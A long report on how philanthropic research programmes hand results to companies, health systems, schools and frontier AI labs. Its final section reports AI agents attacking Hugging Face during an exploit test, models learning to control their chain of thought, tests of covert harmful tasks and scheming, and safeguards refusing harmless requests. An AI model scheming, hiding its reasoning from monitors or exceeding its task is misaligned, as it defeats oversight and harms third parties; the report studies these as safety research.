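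These cases cannot show how much SCALEUP added. Its winners had already come through two competitions, so even without it they would probably have done better than the average start-up. A fair test would compare them with applicants that narrowly missed an award. By May 2021, according to St. John, ARPA-E's projects overall had led to 92 new companies and $5.4 billion of private funding. These totals are also limited as evidence of uptake, because a company can raise a good deal of money before anyone uses its product.

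ARPA-E narrowed the idea in a later call, SCALEUP Ready, which funded only scaling and pre-pilot projects based on inventions from an earlier ARPA-E award, according to Empower Innovation. A foundation could easily copy this rule because it already knows the technology and the team. The restriction also keeps the follow-on funding from becoming another general research fund.

### The companies in Wellcome Leap's showcase

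Wellcome Leap presented some of its programmes' results in San Francisco in January 2026. Its *emerging breakthroughs* (2026) announces ten teams from five programmes but lists eleven. Most are listed under a company or product name, with exceptions such as Baylor, an academic institution, and Medicines360, a non-profit drug company.

Two teams, RiboPro and Centillion, offer machines that make mRNA in a continuous flow, from the research stage up to the quality required for medicines. Eiro is building software that uses biological measurements to predict which depression treatment will suit a patient. Grendel has a simulator on which trainees practise keyhole surgery and get a score. Keysuite offers a cheap, portable kit for keyhole surgery that works without the usual gas supply, and wants local firms to make and service it.

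Research from the programmes has reached teams that intend to sell it. Four of the eleven descriptions are about things the teams are still "building" or "developing", and none of the eleven includes a customer, an investor or a regulatory approval. On that evidence, the teams had products or plans for products in January 2026. The showcase seems to have been partly a way to find them partners, since it gave visitors an address for enquiries about transitions.

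The products face different obstacles. Grendel's simulator isn't used on patients, so it can probably go on sale without approval as a medical device, and a teaching hospital could buy one from its training budget. Eiro has to show in a trial that patients do better when doctors follow its predictions, and then persuade an insurer or health service to pay. RiboPro and Centillion sell to drug developers, who have money but will hesitate to change a manufacturing process that regulators have already accepted. The two also compete with each other, so Leap's programme could succeed even if one of them fails.

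### What became of two focused research organisations

A focused research organisation, or FRO, is a non-profit team with a fixed term and a single technical goal. Convergent Research, a US non-profit founded in 2021, has launched about ten of them. An FRO usually has 10 to 30 full-time staff and $20–50 million to spend over three to seven years (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025, *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*). Unlike a Leap team, whose members stay in their home institutions, an FRO is a separate organisation, so its employees, equipment and any patents need somewhere to go when the term ends.

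Convergent asks each FRO to plan for this from the start and to choose between three kinds of home: a permanent non-profit (".org"), a public service (".gov") or a business (".com"). Each FRO also recruits an "impact committee" of experts who help it find users. Marblestone and colleagues came to believe that proof of concept was not enough and that an FRO has to do a kind of product development. Sam Rodriques, who helped devise the model, says in *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists, that the original guideline was five years of funding, after which an FRO should close or spin out.

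The first FROs are only now reaching that point. Forest Neurotech, formed in 2023, built devices that use ultrasound to observe activity deep in the brain. It bought some of the technology from Butterfly Network, which makes ultrasound chips. AuntMinnie's *Butterfly Network enters agreement with Forest Neurotech* reports that Forest was to pay Butterfly $20 million under a five-year agreement covering licences, chips, services and milestones. Butterfly also expected income from every unit sold if a product reached the market. The deal saved Forest months of work, but a company that wants to sell Forest's device may need Butterfly's permission as well as Forest's.

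Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Forest, began considering a start-up that could take the technology further. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* recounts that an acquaintance put him in touch with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, around September 2024. This led to Merge Labs, which began as an internal project at Forest, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its founders include Norman, Altman and Forest co-founder Tyson Aflalo. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported that Merge Labs announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. The investors include OpenAI and Bain Capital.

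Forest remains a non-profit and works with Merge, according to *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman's New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs*, and Forest's miniaturised device is in an early safety trial in the UK. Merge has raised at least five times the budget of a typical FRO, so finding a successor funder was not the difficulty. Adoption is much further away. Merge's founders expect the work to take many years, and most of the technology they need does not yet exist in a form that doctors could use.

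Convergent set up Cultivarium in 2021 to make it possible to grow and engineer microbes that scientists could not handle in the laboratory. Convergent Research's *Cultivarium* now describes the organisation as a bioengineering firm that helps other laboratories. Watertown Bio, a local newsletter, reported that Cultivarium has joined a scheme run by Renaissance Philanthropy and the UK agency ARIA to develop "frontier research contractors". Renaissance Philanthropy defines these as organisations that pursue an ambitious technical aim on a mix of contracts and grants. The model is Bolt, Beranek & Newman, the company that helped to build the forerunner of the internet for ARPA.

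This arrangement can keep Cultivarium's staff and skills together, which a licence would not do. Laboratories that pay for its help from their own budgets are full adopters. But much of the money could still come from funders, and Wellcome is paying for a programme on fungi and archaea, according to a press release on Business Wire. The share of Cultivarium's income that comes from laboratories' own budgets would show how far it has replaced one form of philanthropic support with another.

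Some companies use an FRO's results without a deal. The Lean FRO develops open software in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Marblestone and colleagues report that the software helped Google DeepMind's systems reach a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that a system from the company Harmonic relied on it to reach gold-medal level a year later. No patents prevented the companies from using the software, but nobody has to pay for its upkeep either, so a foundation may still be paying the programmers while companies depend on their work.

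### When the company wants something else

Many people at foundations worry that a company will continue whatever work sells, which may not be the work they paid for. This could happen with Merge. Much of Forest's work concerned mental health disorders, and Convergent promised in an announcement carried by Business Wire that Forest's tools and discoveries would go to the wider scientific community. Merge plans to begin with medical trials, but its long-term goal is a device that as many people as possible would choose to use, including healthy people. Patients may benefit from the extra money and engineers, but the company's attention may also shift to the larger market.

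The Leap showcase contains milder cases. Maternitec, which came out of the In Utero programme on stillbirth, describes its wearable tracker of a baby's movements as offering reassurance now and early warning of distress in the future. Parents will probably pay for reassurance, so the company could do well without proving that its tracker prevents stillbirths. The mRNA programme aimed to create a network of small factories that could increase production in a pandemic. Drug developers will buy machines for their own medicines, but have little reason to pay for capacity that stands idle in ordinary years.

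A foundation can put access conditions in the licence, specifying who must be able to get the product and at what price. The licence might require the company to sell at cost in poor countries or let universities use the method free for research. It can also cover a single use, such as consumer devices, leaving the rights for treating depression available to somebody else. In case the company shelves the invention, the licence can set deadlines for trials and sales and return the rights to the owner if the company misses them.

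Such conditions have worked at scale. In 2020 Oxford University licensed its Covid-19 vaccine to AstraZeneca, which agreed to sell it without profit during the pandemic, and permanently to poorer countries. In late 2021 the company began to take a modest profit on new orders from other countries. Having a promising vaccine in an emergency gave Oxford unusual bargaining power, much more than a foundation has with an early prototype and one interested firm.

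How much a foundation's condition costs a company depends on where the company expected to make its money. Suppose a start-up needs $30 million to bring a hospital device to market and expects to sell 10,000 a year in rich countries, each at a profit of $600. It would earn $6 million a year and recover the investment in five years. A requirement to sell at cost in poor countries would hardly change this, because the company had not counted on profits there. A price limit that halved its profit in rich countries would double the time to ten years, and most investors would leave. A foundation should therefore use its bargaining power to help the patients the company was likely to ignore.

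Conditions that a company accepts can forbid a high price, but they can't make it develop a product that loses money. Someone also has to check compliance and, if necessary, go to court, which is hard for a programme that has closed. If the company fails or is sold, the new owner may try to escape the terms, so the contract should bind any later holder of the patents. All this has to go into the first research contracts, because once the programme has ended, the university owns the patents, the company wants a quick deal, and the foundation may have no right to take part in the negotiations.

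## Handing results to health systems, schools and governments

A health ministry can want a new test and believe it works, but still be unable to use it for years. The test needs a regulator's approval, money from a budget that other officials control, and nurses trained to act on the result. A foundation can pay for some of this, such as the training, but the rest depends on public bodies.

### What a public service needs first

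A regulator generally has to clear a medical test before a health service can use it in ordinary care. The regulator checks that the test is safe and does what its maker claims, but does not judge whether it is worth buying. Clearance in one country often doesn't apply in another. Teaching software doesn't need this kind of clearance, although some US states keep lists of approved textbooks.

Officials also want evidence from their own population. A blood test that works well in Cambridge may do worse in Kampala, where malaria is common and fewer women know how many weeks pregnant they are. The staff using the test also differ, and a research midwife with an hour for each patient may get better results than a nurse with a queue.

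Somebody then has to include the cost in a budget line, which allows officials to spend public money on a stated purpose. A result that misses one year's budget may have to wait for the next, as the Navy's radio filter did. The line also has to cover costs beyond the purchase price, such as extra appointments for the women a screening test identifies or repairs to classroom tablets.

Staff have to be able to act on what they learn. In KBC's *Oluga calls for stronger media role in reducing maternal, newborn deaths*, a senior health official says that only 37% of Kenyan facilities offering deliveries provide all seven basic emergency functions for childbirth, including treating severe bleeding and resuscitating a newborn. In the other 63%, a better warning would help only if the woman could reach another clinic in time.

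All this requires agreement from several bodies that act separately. In England, one agency regulates medical devices, a separate committee advises ministers on whether to screen everybody, and hospital trusts employ the midwives. Any of them can delay a new test, but none can introduce it alone. A programme director who has persuaded the health minister may find the other bodies harder to persuade.

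### From In Utero to Medicines360

Wellcome Leap's work on stillbirth has gone further towards a public service than most results of philanthropic ARPA-style programmes. In 2022 Leap launched In Utero, a $50 million programme directed by Sarah Stock, a professor and doctor. Wellcome Leap's *In Utero* set the goal of measuring and predicting a baby's development in the womb accurately enough to halve stillbirths, without increasing the number of births that doctors start early. Doctors could otherwise prevent some stillbirths by delivering many more babies before term, which would leave some of those children with health or learning problems.

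Wellcome Leap chose teams from universities and companies in several countries. The universities included Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Makerere in Uganda, so at least one team was in the region with the most stillbirths. Two of the results have since moved towards becoming products. Gordon Smith's team at Cambridge found substances in the mother's blood that may predict pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), poor growth of the baby and diabetes in pregnancy. Rebecca Reynolds's team at Edinburgh worked on photographing the retina, where damage to small blood vessels is visible without surgery.

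In September 2025 Wellcome Leap (2026) announced evidence that a blood test could predict these conditions with more than 80% accuracy from as early as 12 weeks. The figure is the funder's own, and the announcement did not define accuracy. Suppose 5% of women will develop one of the conditions, and the test correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 women, it would flag 40 of the 50 who later become ill, along with 190 of the 950 who stay well. Only about one in six flagged women would become ill. The test could still be very useful for deciding who gets an extra scan or low-dose aspirin, but a positive result would be a poor reason to deliver a baby early.

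In January 2026 Medicines360, the non-profit from Leap's San Francisco showcase, acquired worldwide rights to both technologies from the two universities (Medicines360, 2026) for an undisclosed sum (*A nappy result as Cambridge and Edinburgh maternity tech is acquired*, Business Weekly, 2026). It now leads their development. Medicines360 said at the time that neither technology had approval or clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration or any other regulator. It and Leap were also looking for more funders.

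Medicines360 has experience bringing women's health products to market and now holds the rights, so this was a real handover. But Medicines360 is a supplier, and no one has adopted the tests yet.

A non-profit owner has less reason than an ordinary company to neglect women who cannot pay, and Medicines360 promises to make its products available to all women "from day one". Its chief executive, Andrea Olariu, described a more gradual plan in MedCity News' *Wellcome Leap Medicines360 Partner to Advance Pregnancy and Stillbirth Risk Tools* (2026). She wants tests simple enough for rural areas, and plans to start in the UK and the US and expand later to poorer countries. This makes commercial sense because British and American health systems can pay, but almost half of the world's stillbirths happen in sub-Saharan Africa. The three organisations announced no price or date, either of which would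 make the promise of access firmer.

Programmes on the ARPA model often lose their director when they end, a weakness Leap avoided. Stock now leads efforts to turn the most promising technologies into products, according to Sands, a UK stillbirth charity of which she is a trustee. Sands and In Utero also met people from policy, medical practice, regulation and research to discuss how the UK might use the technologies. Stock is to write what Sands calls an "ambitious route map" for introducing a new form of antenatal care. The route map would have been more useful in 2022, when the research teams still had most of their money.

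### What the current study can prove

Medicines360 is now testing the blood and eye measurements on a much larger group. Tundra Space's *Advancing Stillbirth Prevention Through Innovative Risk Evaluation (ASPIRE) Clinical Study*, a directory entry for the trial, lists a target of 5,500 women who are pregnant with a single baby and have never given birth. The study began on 8 September 2026 and should finish in December 2028. All five listed sites are in the United States.

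In this observational study, researchers take the measurements and record which women develop complications, without changing anyone's care. This is a sensible way to find out how well a test predicts. If 5% of the women develop pre-eclampsia, for instance, the researchers will have about 275 cases to check their predictions against, and a regulator could learn a lot from those.

It cannot show that using the tests prevents stillbirths. At the US rate of slightly more than one stillbirth in 150 births, 5,500 pregnancies would include only about 37 stillbirths. A health ministry that wants to prevent stillbirths would want a trial in which some women get the test, with treatment based on the result, and others get ordinary care. By a standard statistical calculation, such a trial would need about 14,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of stillbirths at that rate. If the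 test cut stillbirths by a fifth, which seems more plausible for a single tool, the trial would need more than 100,000 women.

A trial in a country with more stillbirths could be much smaller and would give that country evidence from its own population. This is a good reason to involve an African health ministry early, in addition to the fact that its patients need the tests most.

### Uzima and the missing country

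On 12 October 2026 the Gates Foundation and Wellcome Leap announced Uzima, a programme intended to show that a group of countries can halve their stillbirth rates within a decade. Each is contributing $50 million over the first three years. Wellcome Leap expects to choose an initial package of tools by early 2027, drawing on In Utero and Gates-funded work. The candidates include blood tests, retinal photographs, AI-assisted ultrasound, sensors for use during labour, and software that helps health workers interpret warning signs. After three years, Uzima will help participating countries expand whatever has worked best.

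The Gates Foundation is acting as a successor funder. Leap's half resembles a transition grant, which the original funder gives near or after a programme's end to help a result reach an adopter. Together they have put twice In Utero's budget into the next stage, much more than most programmes can expect. They have also invited health ministers to shape the work before choosing the tools. The original goal remains, though with a date in the mid-2030s.

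Uzima had no country partner when it was announced. Leap promised to name the first one "in the coming months", but by mid-November it had issued no press release naming one. *New $100 Million Initiative To Halve Stillbirth Deaths* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that an African organisation, the Uzima Foundation, was also a partner, but it does not take the place of a health ministry.

The timetable is also tight for the tests that Medicines360 is developing. The American study ends in December 2028, about ten months before the end of Uzima's first three years. If Uzima includes the tests in its early package, health workers will try them before the main evidence on their accuracy is available. If it waits, it will have little time to test them in Africa before the two funders decide what to expand. Products from other teams may be ready sooner, so Uzima could succeed without the blood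 test that first drew attention to In Utero.

Money for expansion is also missing. Anita Zaidi, who leads the Gates Foundation's work on gender equality, said at the launch that $100 million "is not going to be enough to scale". Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 40 million births a year, so offering even a $5 test in every pregnancy would cost about $200 million a year, twice what the two funders have promised for three years. At the 23% rate in the example above, the test would also flag more than nine million women a year, all of whom would need some follow-up.

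The Beginnings Fund, another philanthropic scheme for the same patients, has made more progress with governments. The fund, which the Gates Foundation also supports, pays for better maternity care in African countries. It relies mostly on known treatments, staff and equipment, so it doesn't have to wait for research. The table compares Uzima in autumn 2026 with the fund's plans for Kenya and mainland Tanzania. The Kenyan plans come from Radio Generation's *Kenya, Beginnings Fund unveil Sh10.3bn plan to cut maternal, newborn deaths*, and the Tanzanian plans from The Rio Times' *Tanzania Signs US$75M Plan for Safer Births* (2026).

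| | Uzima | Kenya | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic money | $100 million over three years | $80 million over five years | $75.4 million over five years |
| Government's part | Open invitation to health ministers | Senior health official co-chairs the steering committee | Head of the health ministry's civil service signed the agreement |
| Government's money | None announced | A rising share, meant to continue after five years | About $167 million over the same five years |
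| Places | No country named | 200 facilities in 21 counties | 210 facilities in 13 regions |
| Staff | No plan announced | Specialised training | Training for about 10,000 workers, about 500 new posts |

In Tanzania the government plans to contribute more than twice as much as the fund, and in Kenya the county governments plan to take part alongside the ministry. Either government may fall short, but the agreements already cover most of what a public service needs apart from the new technology. Uzima has promising technology but very little else that a service needs. It might save years by introducing its tools in hospitals that the Beginnings Fund is already equipping, especially since the two share a funder.

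Uzima will also have trouble measuring whether it has reached its goal. allAfrica's *UCT Tackles Africa's Stilbirth Crisis* describes a study of 33 African Union countries that found persistent gaps in how they record stillbirths. A country that starts counting stillbirths properly will seem to have more of them. The Rio Times reported a similar problem with newborn deaths in Tanzania, where a household survey put them at 24 per 1,000 births in 2022 and clinic records gave 17 for 2024/25. Clinics miss deaths that happen at home, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is progress. A country partner would need to improve its records before it introduced the tools.

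### How India took over Avahan

Between 2009 and 2013 the Gates Foundation transferred Avahan, a large HIV prevention programme, to the Indian government, which took over its funding and management. The foundation had set up Avahan in 2003 in six Indian states for people at high risk, such as sex workers and people who inject drugs. Local charities ran the projects, which offered condoms, treatment for sexually transmitted infections and support from people in the same communities.

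Sara Bennett and colleagues studied the transfer as it happened in *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders* (2015). They surveyed 80 projects on their readiness, surveyed 70 a year after the transfer, and followed 15 in detail. This is unusually good evidence because most evaluations begin after the interesting decisions have been made.

The transfer happened in three rounds, in 2009, 2011 and 2012. The first went badly, but the later two went more smoothly. By then, the large majority of project staff had been trained for the change. The projects also followed the government's rules on clinical care, finance and management before they joined it, and officials were strongly committed to taking them on. Any programme can easily use these three measures of readiness. A charity that starts reporting its spending in the government's format a year before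 the transfer will learn which costs the government won't pay while the foundation can still cover them.

Services continued to reach about as many people as before for at least six months after the transfer. People working in the projects mostly regarded the changes as positive, but government money arrived late, some supplies ran out, and managers had less freedom to adapt their work. People in the communities felt that the programme had become narrower. A government can therefore adopt a programme but lose some of the qualities its funder valued.

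Bennett and colleagues conclude that heavy investment in preparation contributed to the smooth transfer. This is likely, given the difference between the first round and the later ones, though officials had also gained experience by then. Six months is also a short time, because trained staff and existing stocks can keep a service running for a while before a weak budget affects it.

Avahan was a delivery programme, so only part of its experience carries over to a research programme. India already paid charities to run very similar HIV projects, and had a budget, standard contracts and officials to supervise them. Condoms and antibiotics needed no new approval. Uzima has to find a ministry willing to create most of this for tools that are still under development. Avahan also had six years before its first transfer, about twice the length of a typical ARPA-style programme.

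The method of transfer carries over much better. A programme can hand over a few sites first, correct its mistakes and then transfer the rest. It can adopt the government's forms, salaries and purchasing rules in advance. Sema Sgaier and colleagues, in *How the Avahan HIV Prevention Program Transitioned from the Gates Foundation to the Government of India* (2013), also recommend setting aside money for support after the transfer. Most of the problems appear in the months after the handover, when a foundation whose budget has ended can no longer pay for help.

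### Ukraine's three institutions

Can't Wait to Learn, a digital learning programme run by the charity War Child Alliance, went further than Avahan in involving the government early. The programme gives its own account in *What does handing over a programme to government require?*, published by Bond, the UK network of development charities. Ukraine's education ministry approached the charity within weeks of the Russian invasion in February 2022 and asked to build something together. They signed an agreement that July, and from then on they jointly decided on the lessons, data handling, technical design and who would own the result.

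The Ukrainian state now owns and runs the platform, which more than 250,000 children have used. Three government institutions each took over a different part, because no single one was responsible for everything the platform needed. Each signed its own agreement under the main one. The rights to the material, the server passwords and the technical documents were transferred through separate legal steps. A letter from the minister would not have transferred any of these, and the platform would have been of little use to the state without the server passwords.

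The programme's staff think most charities do this in the wrong order, building a product and then looking for a government department to take it. By then, the charity owns the rights and its engineers run the software, so separating the software from the charity is expensive. Bond suggests asking what would remain if the funding stopped, and who would own it. Directors could also ask who would pay for it. Bond covers ownership and administration in detail but gives no figure for Ukraine's spending on the platform, so it is hard to judge how secure the platform's future is.

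The early work also produced little that a donor could count, because negotiating with three institutions adds no children to the year's total. The programme had donors who accepted this, but its staff argue that funders who judge progress mainly by the number of people reached discourage charities from working with governments early. ARPA-style programmes may be prone to this mistake because they are built around measurable milestones. A director can avoid it by making a signed agreement with each responsible office a milestone.

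Ukraine was also an exceptionally willing partner. Its schools needed remote lessons immediately, and the ministry made contact first. A foundation that brings its own idea to a country at peace will probably get a slower response.

### EF+Math and the school market

The United States has more than 13,000 school districts, many of which choose their own teaching materials, and no national ministry that can sign a contract for all of them. EF+Math, a five-year philanthropic programme that ended in spring 2026, therefore had to get its results to many separate buyers.

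The programme belonged to the Advanced Education Research & Development Fund (AERDF), a US non-profit that runs fixed-term research programmes in education. The programme tried to improve mathematics in grades 3 to 8, roughly ages 8 to 14, by strengthening executive function, the mental skills that Leap's playrooms are also meant to measure. More than 700 teachers, researchers and developers took part. edCircuit's *AERDF Announces Outcomes of Five-Year R&D Effort on Math* lists products, training materials for teachers, research papers and a public resource library that collects them.

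The products have taken different routes. A company acquired CueThinkEF+, a problem-solving program, and sells it. MathFluency+ and InsightMath belong to MIND Education, an organisation that already supplies schools. Fraction Ball teaches fractions through a version of basketball, and a school could probably start using it without permission. InsightMath is harder to get adopted because it is a complete curriculum, which a district usually chooses for several years at a time. Even a district that wants it may have to wait until its current curriculum is due for replacement.

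AERDF says that schools are using some of the products and that the products measurably improve learning, but its announcement of the results included no test scores and named no district that pays for a product. The programme aimed to improve results "dramatically", and a district would reasonably ask how much better its pupils would do than similar pupils with ordinary lessons, and who had checked. The acquisition of CueThinkEF+ is encouraging, since the buyer presumably expects to sell it, but by itself it shows only that the product has a supplier. A list of districts that renewed their subscriptions after the grants ended would be much better evidence of adoption.

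The resource library suits the research papers and the advice on working with teachers, because anyone can use them and they need little maintenance. It suits training materials less well, because busy teachers seldom look for courses, and a district that wants to train 300 teachers needs somebody to run the training. AERDF still has other programmes and can maintain the website. A foundation that closes completely would need to find a university or library to take over its website, and ought to pay for several years of upkeep in advance.

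### Losing a government adopter

A government can adopt a result and later abandon it for reasons unrelated to how well it works. The mildest of these reasons is a change of minister. According to Sassmannshausen, Ghana's health minister said at Uzima's launch that a government's duty to its people should not shrink when outside money does. But ministers often leave within a few years, and a successor may prefer their own project. Agreements with the permanent officials who write the budget give some protection, as do agreements with regional governments, which is one advantage of Kenya's plan to involve its counties.

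A programme can also lose its funding while everyone still supports it. After an election or a fall in tax revenue, a finance ministry may cut new items first because fewer people depend on them. Raising the government's share of the cost over time, as in Kenya, reduces this risk because the government gets used to paying before the donor leaves. It also reveals problems early, since a government that misses its payment in the second year, when it owes only a small part of the cost, is unlikely to pay the whole amount in the sixth.

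The loss of an entire agency is the hardest case to plan for. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for medicines, health workers and schooling in many poorer countries for more than 60 years. In early 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and cancelled most of the agency's programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over what was left. Anyone relying on USAID to buy a new product lost both the budget and the responsible officials within months. Better evidence for a product would have made little difference, because the government did not close the agency over the merits of any product. Safety institutes face a similar risk, since they too depend on ministers' continued support.

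USAID had also contained a small fund that worked rather like an ARPA-style programme. Development Innovation Ventures, founded in 2010, gave modest grants to test new ways of reducing poverty and larger ones to those that did well. The Associated Press reported in February 2026 that it had started again as a charity. The charity preserves a good method of choosing projects and can act as a successor funder for other people's results. But the old fund belonged to an agency with offices in dozens of countries and money for putting a proven idea into regular use. Like any other foundation, the charity has to look for governments to do that.

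A programme can limit the damage by not depending on one public body. Uzima plans to work in several countries, so it could survive the loss of one if the others have their own suppliers and trained staff. The contract can also allow another organisation to use the product if the first adopter stops. This matters most when a government takes full ownership, as in Ukraine, because a state that no longer maintains a platform may still hold the only rights to it. A clause letting the charity keep a working copy would be much easier to obtain at signing than after the ministry has lost interest.

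## Handing AI safety results to frontier labs

A frontier lab can take up an outside result much faster than a health ministry can, because it doesn't have to wait for a regulator or a yearly budget, already employs people who understand the work, and can run a new test within days of receiving it. It can drop the result just as quickly, often without telling anyone. The best public record of what labs use is the system card, the document in which a lab reports the tests and safeguards applied to a released model.

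### What a lab has to do with each kind of result

A programme can give a lab a test, a software tool, a method for training or monitoring models, a finding that changes the lab's policy, or people the lab hires.

| Result | What the lab must do to use it | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Run it on its own models, find human scores to compare with, decide which score would matter | Models soon get full marks |
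| Software tool | Fit it to internal systems, check its security, maintain it | Nobody at the lab has the job of looking after it |
| Training or monitoring method | Rebuild it for each new model and pay for the computing | It fails on a larger model, or makes the product slower or less helpful |
| Finding that changes a policy | Persuade a senior person to change a rule | The same person, or a successor, can change it back |
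| People | Offer them jobs | The programme loses whoever maintained its tools |

Tests are the easiest results to hand over, though the lab still has work to do. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory with Eric Schmidt as its main early backer, wrote a set of questions called ProtocolQA. Each question presents a common laboratory procedure containing a serious mistake, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which are harder, and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them for comparison. OpenAI set a warning level of 54%, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile. Astra, its most capable released model, scored 41%, or 45% if every refusal counts as a right answer. OpenAI could do all this from the published questions, without a contract or help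 from FutureHouse.

Tests that let a model run software need more care. ExploitGym, an academic test, gives a model a known software flaw from which to build a working attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on difficult ExploitGym problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI now uses an updated version of the test that runs entirely offline. A programme that hands over such a test should include instructions for containing it, because a lab that has had one such accident will examine the next outside tool closely.

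Methods are the hardest results to hand over because they have no fixed form that a lab can install. OpenAI uses small programs called activation classifiers, which monitor patterns inside a model as it writes and pause the answer if it seems about to turn harmful. These patterns differ between models, so the company trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each one. An outside team could give OpenAI only instructions for building the classifiers and some evidence that they work.

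The lab also has to pay to run a method after building it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all of Astra's tool use for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. Other safeguards make the model less useful. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards refused 83% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, up from 66% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, an increase that a lab with many biologists among its customers would notice.

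Some methods work on one model and fail on the next. Many safety researchers have hoped to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works best if the model cannot control what it writes there. OpenAI measured this control by giving models odd rules for their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the rules in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16% and Astra in 61%. The assumption that models cannot control their chain of thought weakened badly within two generations, and a three-year programme could easily span more than two.

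A lab can act on a finding without any engineering, by changing its rules on when to release a model or who can use it. Hiring the programme's researchers is also simple, and probably transfers more knowledge than any document, because they can rebuild their method inside the lab with full access to its models. However, much of what they learn there stays secret, and the programme's other users may lose the only people who could answer their questions.

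### A count from OpenAI's system card

In the 29 September 2026 version of the Astra card, OpenAI describes 19 current tests of dangerous capabilities that it ran itself. This count excludes tests it was retiring and assessments led by its own experts. The table sorts the 19 tests by who made them.

| Area | Made outside OpenAI | Built by OpenAI with outside data or partners | OpenAI's own |
|---|---|---|---|
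| Biology and chemistry | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Automating AI research | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The eight outside tests are SecureBio's questions on virology, ProtocolQA, a test from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, four public tests of hacking skill (ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench) and PostTrainBench, in which a model tries to improve another model. OpenAI changed several of them. For example, it found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader could not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited, so it built a better grader and sent it to the test's maintainer.

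OpenAI names no funder for any of the 19 tests. Philanthropy helped pay for at least two of the eight outside tests, since SecureBio has had grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and FutureHouse had money from Schmidt. A third came from Dyno, a commercial company. For the other five, a reader would have to check the acknowledgements in each test's paper.

The pattern is different for alignment (whether a model does what its developer and users intend), which is probably the subject philanthropic safety funders have cared about most. OpenAI built all eight of its main alignment tests itself, although one uses ExploitGym's problems. Several of the tests depend on OpenAI's own products or on records of its employees' work, which an outside team could not have obtained. Specialists in viruses and computer security, by contrast, existed long before frontier labs did, and their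 questions work on any model.

Outside groups tested Astra's alignment using their own tests and staff. OpenAI names five outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research looked at alignment, SecureBio at biology, Irregular at cyberattacks, and Gray Swan at attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. The institute is publicly funded, Irregular and Gray Swan are companies, and SecureBio and Apollo both relied on philanthropy in their early years. Four more private firms, which OpenAI does not name, tried to break the safeguards.

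Other labs also mention the UK institute and Apollo. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a section on each, and Google named both among the outside bodies that assessed Gemini 3 in November 2025. Competing labs have also used the same test. SHADE-Arena, which Anthropic helped build, checks whether a model can secretly do a harmful task while doing an ordinary one. Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI used it for Astra. A test that several labs use is worth more to a funder than one used by a single lab, because if one lab drops it, the others may keep it.

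### What the cards leave out

A system card lists the outside tests a lab used but omits those it tried and rejected or never looked at, so the eight in OpenAI's card could be most of the good tests available or a small fraction of them.

The cards also give little detail about methods. OpenAI describes changes to Astra's training in general terms, including the choice of data and how it graded the model's behaviour, and does not credit any of them to an outside paper. The company keeps a longer report on its safeguards internal, partly because some details would help attackers. A foundation that paid for a training method may therefore never learn whether a lab uses it unless someone at the lab tells it.

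OpenAI also doesn't state whether it paid the five outside testers, or how much. This matters because a lab has adopted a test only if it pays for its regular use. OpenAI spends its own staff time and computing on ProtocolQA, so it has adopted that test. If a charity pays Apollo's staff to test a lab's model, the lab has only given them access.

Some models are released without a system card of their own. The card OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 Pro covered only the less powerful GPT-5.4 Thinking. Cards also vary in length and candour. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, which he described as giant doorstops.

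Labs write system cards about their own products, and readers dispute their conclusions. A LessWrong commentary, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, rejects OpenAI's confidence that Astra cannot hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that some of the model's better behaviour may be a warning sign. OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to add that a test without failures does not prove a model is reliable elsewhere. Anyone counting the outside tests in system cards should record the date of each version.

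### Apollo, METR and a set of exam questions

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, started in 2023 with about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its developer or user would not accept. Apollo provided the tests, and OpenAI provided its models and a training method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts.

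The researchers wrote rules against covert action and deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on them, and compared the models' behaviour before and after on 26 tests. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. A few serious failures remained, and the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which explained part of the improvement. A charity could not have run this study alone, because OpenAI had to retrain its commercial models and let outsiders read their reasoning.

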